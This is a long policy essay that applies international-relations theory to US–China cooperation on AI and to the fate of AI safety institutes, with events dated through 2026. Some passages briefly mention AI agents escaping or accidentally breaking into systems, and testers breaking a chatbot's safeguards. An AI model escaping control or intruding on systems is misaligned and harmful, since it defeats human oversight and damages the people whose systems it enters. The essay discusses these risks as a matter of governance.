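Defenders of weak declarations reply that such declarations can be a first step. In 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later they adopted limits in Montreal, which they tightened several times afterwards. By 1987, governments that would have refused the limits in 1985 had seen stronger scientific evidence and begun to expect substitutes for the chemicals.

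AI safety frameworks have followed a similar path. They began as voluntary company policies, became a promise at the Seoul summit, and are now a legal duty in California. The promise may have made the law easier to pass, since a company could hardly call a duty impossible after publicly accepting it. But it probably did not start the legislative process, because California legislators had introduced a stricter bill, which would also have required safety plans, three months before the summit.

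The White House accord gained its first deadlines within ten weeks. Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and announced the dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees was weaker, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January. From 1 January, an observer who knows that a company has hired no auditor can identify a breach, which nobody could have done in September, when the accord had no deadlines.

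Voluntary commitments do not become binding on their own, though. As Crowell & Moring notes, the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies, and three years later the federal government was again asking for voluntary ones. A signed accord can also give legislators a reason to wait. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles, but the signatories have agreed only that a law may make sense over time. The December announcement set no penalty for a company that misses a date.

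## Why economic cooperation comes more easily than security cooperation

Governments have been far better at cooperating to lower tariffs than to limit weapons. Industrial countries' average tariffs fell from about 22% when GATT began in 1947 to under 5% by the end of the century. In roughly the first four decades of that period, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from a handful to about 70,000, even though the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements. Keohane based his theory mostly on economic cooperation, so how well it fits AI depends partly on whether an AI agreement is more like a tariff cut or an arms treaty.

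### What a betrayed partner loses

Charles Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, pointed out that trade and arms can both be repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. He thought the main difference was the harm to a government that cooperates while its partner cheats. If France breaks a tariff agreement, American exporters lose some sales, and Washington can raise its own tariffs a few months later. But a government that scraps its tanks while its neighbour secretly builds more could lose a war before it has time to respond. Cheating on arms agreements is also harder to detect. Customs officers have to apply a tariff openly, and the importers who pay it complain at once, but an army can hide a weapons programme for years.

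Robert Jervis (1982) added in *Security Regimes* that a government that wants only to be safe often does the same things as one that plans to attack, such as buying weapons or seeking control of a border region. Its neighbours cannot tell which it is, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Jervis thought governments could form a security regime only if the great powers preferred a regulated order, each believed that the others did too, none saw expansion as the best route to safety, and all thought war would harm them. His best example was the Concert of Europe, in which the powers that had defeated Napoleon consulted one another and held back from exploiting each other's temporary weaknesses. By his dating, it worked well only from 1815 to 1823. He doubted that the superpowers' restraint in the Cold War amounted to a regime, because each side's immediate interests explained most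 of it.

### The trust needed for a first step

The repeated game shows why the harm from betrayal matters so much at the start. Suppose a state has a discount factor of 0.8 and thinks its partner is either a reciprocator, which cooperates until it is cheated, or a cheat, which always defects. The state can begin by cooperating and stop if the partner defects, or defect throughout. S is again the payoff from being betrayed.

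| Total payoff to the state | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins by cooperating** | 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 | S + 4 |
| **Always defects** | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 |

The 4 in S + 4 and in 5 + 4 is the value of mutual defection from the second round onwards. Beginning with cooperation gains the state 6 if its partner is a reciprocator and costs it 1 − S if its partner is a cheat. If p is the probability of a reciprocator, cooperating first is worthwhile when

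6p ≥ (1 − S)(1 − p).

If S, the payoff from being betrayed, has its usual value of 0, p must be at least 1/7, or about 14%. If S is −20, because the victim might lose territory instead of sales, p must be at least 21/27, or about 78%.

The condition for sustaining cooperation is still δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), or 0.5, because it does not depend on S. Two governments that already trusted each other could therefore sustain a disarmament pact as easily as a tariff pact with the same T, R and P. But governments may never reach that level of trust, because each would need to be nearly four-fifths sure that the other would cooperate before it dared to go first.

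Slow detection also increases the trust needed for cooperation. If each side needs two rounds to discover a betrayal, the required trust rises from 14% to 39% in the trade example and from 78% to 93% in the security example. Governments can lower this requirement by limiting the damage from betrayal. If early warning lets the victim respond in time, so that its payoff is −5 instead of −20, a 50% chance that the other side is a reciprocator is enough.

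### Mearsheimer's criticism and the reply

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) that institutionalists had dealt with only the easier half of the problem, because they treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and said little about war. A state that may one day have to fight its partner also worries that the partner will gain more from a deal, even if neither side cheats. Mearsheimer thought this worry applied to economics too, since wealth pays for armies. In his view, institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. He held that NATO's rules did little to keep it together, and that it lasted because its members needed American protection against the Soviet Union.

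Joseph Grieco, another realist, had expressed the worry about relative gains as a formula in which a state subtracts a fraction k of its rival's lead from its own payoff. Suppose a deal gives A 3 and B 6, while each gets 1 without it. B's lead is 3, so A values the deal at 3 − 3k and accepts only if k is below two-thirds. A country that expects its partner to remain friendly might have a k close to zero.

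American officials often talk about AI as if k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, were high. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. China would have to value the reduction in risk highly to accept a bargain that preserved its rival's lead.

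In their 1995 reply, besides their argument about dividing gains, Keohane and Martin argued that if governments fear deception more in military affairs, they should value reliable information about their partners more there. The example above supports this. Suppose the state thinks there is an even chance that its partner is a reciprocator. If being betrayed gives it a payoff of 0, it begins by cooperating and expects 9.5. Learning its partner's type beforehand would raise that to 10, so the information is worth 0.5. If being betrayed gives it −20, it defects and expects 7. The information would again raise its expected payoff to 10, so it is now worth 3, six times as much.

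They also asked why governments had spent so much on NATO and other institutions if these made no difference. They thought relative gains mattered only when there are few important states and one of them can use today's advantage to harm another later, conditions that scholars had begun to specify. This is a sensible limit on Mearsheimer's argument, but the argument may still apply to frontier AI. Only two states lead the field, and officials in at least one of them believe that the winner's advantage could last.

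Keohane and Martin's point about information explains why a government would want an institution that reports on its rival, but the rival also has to agree to be monitored.

### Monitoring that reveals too little or too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains why a government may refuse an arms agreement even if it means to comply. A government will limit its weapons only if it can check that the other side is doing the same. But inspectors who count missiles also learn where they are, which would help an attacker. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating without endangering the side being watched.

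Suppose inspectors need access to at least 60% of a country's military sites to be confident that it is complying, while its generals think that access to more than 40% would expose the country to attack. No level of access satisfies both. If a new technique lets inspectors be confident with only 30%, any level between 30% and 40% would satisfy both. The missile limits of 1972 met both requirements because satellites could count silos without anyone going inside.

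Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq shows how hard the trade-off is to escape. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed weapons inspectors partly because it feared they would help the United States attack it. Outsiders understandably took the obstruction as a sign that it still had something to hide. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

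AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, whereas examining a missile does not give an inspector a missile. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It also argues that the US government has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home if it chooses. Its analysts therefore expect that serious international governance may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than coordination.

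That conclusion may be too pessimistic about techniques that would reveal less. If a device let an inspector confirm how much computing a training run had used without seeing the model, both governments might accept that level of access. But engineers would have to convince two suspicious security services that the device did nothing else.

### Where AI falls on the scale

AI does not have a single place between tariffs and missiles, because governments can make very different promises about it.

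| Promise | Harm if the partner cheats | Speed of the harm | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use common testing methods** | Wasted effort and misleading comparisons | Slow | Good, if testers publish their results |
| **Report accidents** | A missed warning, and secrets given away for nothing in return | Days | Fair, once a victim has found the damage |
| **Hold back a dangerous model** | The partner gains a lead | Months | Mixed; large training runs are visible, secret use is not |
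| **Keep people in charge of military decisions** | A lost battle | Minutes, once fighting has begun | Very poor in peacetime |

Lipson's reasoning implies that governments should be most willing to make the promises at the top of the table. They have done the most there, through the International Network's joint tests.

The same model can matter to all four promises. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair them or an army exploit them, and the chips that run it are both a commercial export and a military asset. American officials have disagreed about whether to treat the chips as exports or as military assets. KJZZ reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would not mind selling none,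 though he acknowledged that China would then make its own.

### Declarations on military AI

Most civilian AI institutions do not cover the issues in the bottom row of the table. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. Governments have addressed military AI mainly through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and a declaration led by the United States.

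| Text | United States | China | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023** | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 states |
| **Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023** | Wrote it | Did not endorse | More than 50 states |
| **REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024** | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 states |
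| **REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026** | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of the 85 states attending |

None of these texts is legally binding. In the Political Declaration, governments pledge to review military AI for compliance with international law, test it, train its users, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped the passage before other governments endorsed the text. The endorsing states met in 2024 and set up working groups, but most of these states are American allies or partners, which have little reason to fear one another's weapons. They can learn from each other without solving the problem that Lipson and Jervis described.

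Two meetings in February 2026 come closest to a direct comparison of military and civilian cooperation. The United States and China both declined to endorse the military text at A Coruña, Spain, but later that month both endorsed the civilian declaration in New Delhi. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described the same pressure on commanders, telling VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. An army that waits for an officer's approval while its enemy does not could lose a great deal within minutes.

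The comparison has weaknesses, though. A government can break a non-binding declaration without penalty, so fear of betrayal does not fully explain why it would refuse to sign one. It may expect its own lawyers and legislators to take the text more seriously than its rival's lawyers and legislators will. Other disputes can also keep governments from signing. Some delegates at A Coruña blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and the United States had refused a civilian text in Paris a year before. China declined the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but joined Biden in affirming a similar principle two months later. China evidently had no fixed objection to the idea, and may have preferred to settle it with the United States alone.

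### Why the Geneva talks failed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi authorised them at a summit in Woodside, California. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic. They turned the conversation to American export controls, which Beijing regarded as an attempt to hold China back.

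The participants' account suggests that the delegations did not share an idea of what interests they had in common, so they had not reached the question of how to verify an agreement. Keohane's theory starts from common interests, and Jervis's second condition is that each side believes the other shares them. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, thought that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with AI that could match people at any intellectual task, and so found talk of losing control of it abstract. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that Americans saw one race, while the Chinese saw several and concentrated on putting AI to use across their economy.

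Some Americans suspected that China was misrepresenting its priorities. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was uninterested in the most advanced AI and thought it had fallen behind because it was short of computing power. The newspaper adds that Beijing has gained concessions in earlier negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party, such as when it joined the World Trade Organization. An American who believes this will see even an honest Chinese statement about priorities as a bargaining tactic.

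### Why Washington came back

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but by his account the team took a more laissez-faire view and showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to shared alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, the Anthropic model that could break into government, financial and hospital systems. Remler said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Officials from both countries quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

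The incidents of the following months gave both governments more to worry about, and Chinese views seem to have shifted too. In 2024, Beijing's delegates treated loss of control as theoretical. By September 2026, 玉渊谭天, the account linked to the state broadcaster, was proposing that the two governments start by agreeing which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. This commentary is not a negotiating position, but Chinese state media would be unlikely to promote an agenda the government considered a trap.

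Domestic politics in the United States probably helped. KJZZ notes that Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi while he was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But just before the May summit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw almost no support for formal talks among American policymakers, because they regarded AI as a race that only one country could win.

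### AI at the trade table

The American delegation to the earlier US-China talks on AI in Geneva came from the National Security Council and the State Department. In September 2026, by contrast, the two sides discussed AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, along with tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, although the two countries had already held the Geneva talks.

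This arrangement has some advantages over the Geneva talks. The trade negotiators had already met seven times and expected to meet again, so neither side had to create a shadow of the future for AI alone. They also normally discuss subjects close to chips, so they could bargain over the grievance that diverted the Geneva talks. In theory, Washington could relax a chip restriction in return for Chinese reports on dangerous models. So far it has tightened restrictions instead, with its November rule on renting chips abroad.

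The arrangement also affects what the governments can promise. Bessent and He Lifeng can negotiate about companies, exports and perhaps the testing of commercial models. They do not command either country's armed forces, and a finance ministry is poorly placed to judge whether a general has kept a person in charge of a weapon. If the governments are to do more about military AI than mention it in an interview, defence officials will probably have to join the talks or hold their own.

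Trade quarrels could also interrupt work on AI. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen, a former Chinese trade official, called economic ties an "anchor" for the relationship but said Washington needed to deal with the friction over chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. An unrelated dispute has interrupted cooperation before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on climate change, which threatens both countries, as well as cooperation against drugs and several military channels.

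### Whether the November exchange took place

The next exchange on AI was due by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting of about an hour. On 24 November, Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. United Daily News had given the date as 27 November, without naming a source.

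As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the exchange took place. They may have met privately, or the meeting may have been delayed by a few weeks, which would not be unusual. Some secrecy would be sensible. Triolo told VOA that how long the incident channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

The trade talks left a clearer public record. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The officials announced no new market access, so the farm talks had not achieved much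 either, but farmers and exporters in both countries knew that they had taken place.

George Chen, a consultant who attended the business summit in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. Lipson would expect this. If China buys fewer soybeans than it promised, the shortfall appears in customs figures and costs American farmers income, but it does not threaten US security. Downs and Jones argue that a good record in one area is weak evidence of how a state will behave in another where the stakes are different, so trust earned over soybeans may not carry over to AI.

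### Accidents and crime as shared dangers

Many supporters of talks accept that Washington and Beijing will not agree to limit their most capable models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". These supporters argue that the two governments can still cooperate against dangers neither wants, such as runaway agents or criminals who use AI to make biological weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risks was the "low-hanging fruit".

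The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is good evidence for this view. It set rules for warships and aircraft that followed one another closely. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and dangerous encounters became less common. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or require either side to reveal its plans, so the officers could reduce a risk that neither government wanted while both continued to compete.

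Governments that share a danger may still have reasons to stay silent about it. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's systems. Telling Beijing would do Washington 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the report reveals about American technology. If Washington says nothing, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate, which would do Washington 15 units of harm. Washington is better off reporting if the chance of this is above 2/15, or about 13%. A government that is confident the other side will never notice, or will not overreact, may keep quiet. An institution can make reporting less harmful to the government that reports, for example by getting both sides to agree not to use reports for propaganda.

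Crime is a harder case than accidents. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against drugs and online fraud had produced good results, and Trump credited work with China for a 97% fall in fentanyl arriving by sea. Trump's figure is weak evidence, because most of the fentanyl that American officials seize comes over the land border with Mexico. China also suspended drug cooperation in 2022 and resumed it only after the Woodside summit, so it had treated a common problem as something to bargain with.

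Governments also find it hard to separate AI crime from their own rivalry. To warn Beijing about a criminal's method of attack, Washington might have to describe an unpatched flaw in widely used software, which Chinese intelligence could then exploit. The criminals may also have official protection. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Bessent now says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. If each country's remedy is a bigger lead over the other, AI crime no longer gives them the shared interest that the case for cooperation depends on.

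The case for cooperation is strongest where a warning gives the recipient little it could use as a weapon. An alert that an AI agent has escaped, with the addresses it is using and how to shut it down, meets this condition fairly well. Methods of spotting customers who try to order dangerous DNA might also meet it, because two states with advanced laboratories would learn little from each other that would help them make a weapon.

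## AI institutions after the United States changed policy in 2025

The United States helped found the International Network in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office with a different view of AI safety. If Mearsheimer was right that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, the Network should have declined once its strongest member lost interest. Keohane gave a reason to think it might last anyway.

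### Why members keep what they would not build

Keohane expects a regime to survive even in conditions that would have discouraged governments from founding it, because a regime is easier to maintain than to create. Suppose a joint testing body costs 100 to create and 5 a year to run, and yields 8 a year. Governments that look ten years ahead would not build it, because they would spend 150 to get 80. If the body already exists, they can't recover the 100, and running it for another ten years would cost 50 and yield 80, so they would keep it.

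If founding an institution takes 100 units of resources and running it takes 5 a year, a new institution must produce benefits of at least 15 a year over ten years to be worth founding, while an existing one needs to produce only 5 a year to be worth keeping. If one government's change of policy reduces the benefits from 20 a year to 8, the members will keep the institution, although they would not found it now. They may keep it even at 4 a year if they think the drop is temporary, because they would lose only 3 units over three years, while founding it again would take 100.

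But the body also has to remain useful without the member that lost interest. Suppose half of the yield of 8 comes from American engineers and American models. If the United States leaves and running costs stay at 5, the other members get a yield of only 4 and should close the body. The trade regime faced less of this risk because by the 1970s Western Europe and Japan also had large markets to offer. The Network's other members cannot easily replace American companies, which build most of the leading AI models outside China.

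Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, accepts that institutions persist because they are easier to maintain than to create, but considers this explanation incomplete. She studied NATO, which still existed a decade after the Soviet threat disappeared. She divides an institution's norms, rules and procedures into general assets, which serve many purposes, and specific assets, which serve one. For example, NATO's plans for stopping a Soviet advance across Germany were of little use after 1991, but its joint command could run a peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Wallander expected that an alliance that could only deal with external threats would disappear when those threats did. To adapt, an alliance needed both general assets and assets suited to its new problems, which in NATO's case were instability and mistrust.

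AI testing bodies have both general and specific assets. A sound method for reporting the uncertainty of a score is useful whether the test concerns fraud or biological weapons, while a set of questions about one pathogen is useful for little else. Britain's institute also maintains Inspect, a free software framework for running tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The institute's early access to unreleased models is a much more specific asset, because it depends on a few American companies and on their government's tolerance.

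An AI institution can also keep its name and members after it has stopped working. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray classified international economic organisations by whether they still made progress on their mandates. About 52% did, about 10% were effectively dead, and the other 38% were "zombies", which were still active but made no progress. Organisations were more likely to keep making progress if their secretariats had some autonomy and could attract capable staff. Keohane's argument also helps to explain the zombies, since members have little reason to close a body that requires almost nothing from them.

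### A year of new names

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain, which like the United States had not signed the summit's declaration, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute was not looking into freedom of speech. He added in a written statement to the UK Parliament that the institute did not decide what counted as bias, and that the new name better reflected what its staff had always done. He was probably trying to reassure American critics, who associated AI safety with censorship, without changing the institute's work.

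The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The testing staff were what Wallander calls a general asset, because the skills they had acquired for the Biden administration's purposes were equally useful for the centre's unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek, published that September.

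The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made similar changes to its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 outside organisations. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it new aims, such as encouraging the use of American AI. Existing members could stay if they accepted the new structure. One of the consortium's six working groups still deals with chemical and biological security, and another drafts standards for testing.

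The International Network changed its name in December 2025, when members met in San Diego alongside a large AI research conference. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the new name reflected the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its announcement also named Britain as coordinator and still listed the United States as a member. Within ten months, the Network and its two most prominent institutes had all dropped "safety" from their names. If the word was what Washington objected to, the other members could keep the United States in by renaming the Network, which was far easier than building a new one.

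### Leaving some bodies and staying in others

In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. They included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an obvious model for the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps poorer countries improve their cybersecurity. The United States had already announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The International Network was not on the list. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords later that month that the United States was a member of the Network.

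In February 2026, the United States was similarly willing to share measurement methods and sign a voluntary text, but not to support a UN body that might judge American technology. The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US government had not nominated the panel's two American members. A few days later, it endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration while rejecting global governance of AI.

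The US government softened its attitude to testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A New York Times article in The Indian Express reports that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and that it published its findings within six days. The article also reports that the Trump administration was considering rules similar to Britain's approach for vetting AI models. Talks with China on AI risks also resumed that spring. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the Mythos test made other governments keen to learn from the institute.

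The same alarm also led Washington to use export controls, which in June forced Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models. A speaker in the House of Lords said that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government later lifted some of the restrictions, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. A government that takes dangerous models more seriously may want its allies to test them or may want to keep them at home.

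### The block on British access

Britain's access to American models rested on two voluntary arrangements. The first was the April 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes, which included an agreement to "share model access", according to the AI Security Institute's summary. Under the second, developers gave the British institute their models before release, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to require this.

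Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so it had not lost access to every American developer's models.

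In mid-September, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reported that British officials soon suspected that Washington was involved. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico had two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration official said that Washington wanted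 to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

The requested delay could have had the same effect as a ban. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before release. If the American review takes 20 days, British testers have 10 left. If it takes 30, they can test the model only after its public release, unless the company agrees to postpone the release for them.

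The report appeared the week Burnham was at the UN promoting the institute. Trump called the idea of worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". British ministers lobbied Washington and the companies over the next weeks. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned discussions at the UN and at the King's gathering of AI developers in Scotland.

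The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. LBC repeats the Telegraph's account that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, calls the change a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

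Much of this account still depends on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Britain's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | The director's letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked developers to withhold models | Politico's two anonymous sources; a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Washington wanted to secure its own systems first | One anonymous American official |
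| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference from the timing |
| The White House reversed the request after British lobbying | The Telegraph; Narayan confirmed weeks of talks to "retain access" |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan's speech; results published in December |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Britain regained access after 17 days. This figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the White House may have made its request earlier. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

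Narayan's example does not prove that the two companies had resumed sharing, because Politico had not named Google. The institute's test results are better evidence that OpenAI had. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours, and the test had taken five months to build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Narayan did not say whether Anthropic had since supplied Mythos 5.1.

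The episode offers limited support for Keohane. The 2024 agreement did not prevent the request, and according to published accounts, which do not mention the Network, ministers got it reversed. But the ministers were defending an existing arrangement, and persuading American companies and the White House to open unreleased models to a foreign agency for the first time would probably have taken longer than a few weeks.

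### Signs of life

Britain's institute is not a zombie in Gray's sense. The New York Times counted roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million of government backing. Some had turned down far higher pay at AI companies, so the institute could attract the capable people that Gray thought organisations needed. It has worked under three prime ministers and outlasted its parent department, which Computer Weekly described as "now-defunct" in July 2026. It is also taking on new tasks, such as helping to develop ways to contain AI agents that cause incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. However, outsiders see only part of its work because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

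The American centre has fewer resources. The New York Times reported that the centre would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly what Congress had given its predecessor two years earlier. It has continued to evaluate models, and its later tests served the new administration's aims as well as the old one's. This work is a poor measure of American interest in cooperation, because a government can test models entirely for its own benefit.

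The Network has no large shared budget to examine, so its joint work is the best evidence.

| Date | Joint work | American part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First testing exercise | One of three institutes that ran the tests; chair of the Network |
| February 2025 | Second testing exercise | Helped with the cybersecurity tests |
| July 2025 | Third testing exercise | Not among the listed participants |
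| December 2025 | San Diego meeting | Host country and listed member; Britain became coordinator |
| February 2026 | Points of agreement on evaluation | NIST published its own announcement |
| July 2026 | First guidance for outside evaluators | Issued in the Network's name |

The United States was the only one of the ten members that did not take part in the third exercise. Its centre had received a new name and new instructions only the month before, and may not have been ready. The second exercise came three months after the first, and the third came five months after that, but the Network does not appear to have announced a fourth in the 17 months since. It has instead produced documents, which take less staff time and require no access to new models.

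Some members have also made separate agreements. The AI Security Institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership. They promised regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and work on compatible security standards, but will only "explore" coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the text in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Such agreements could keep members sharing expertise if the United States left the Network, but neither Canada nor Australia can give Britain access to unreleased American models.

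### Three explanations for survival

In Keohane's account, members keep an institution because its work is worth more than its upkeep. Britain's effort to regain access and American evaluators' use of its software both fit this account. Companies also benefit, because the British institute's staff share the problems they find with developers, who try to fix them. The New York Times reports that the staff broke through the safeguards of an OpenAI chatbot in about six hours. This evidence mostly concerns the British institute, so it shows less about whether Washington values the Network.

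Fear of AI incidents explains the renewed interest in AI institutions in 2026 better than it explains their survival. Governments renamed the Network in December 2025, and the United States left it off the withdrawal list in January 2026, months before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Fear also does not predict what a government will do with an institution. After Mythos, the White House considered testing rules like Britain's, then reportedly tried to keep new models from British testers.

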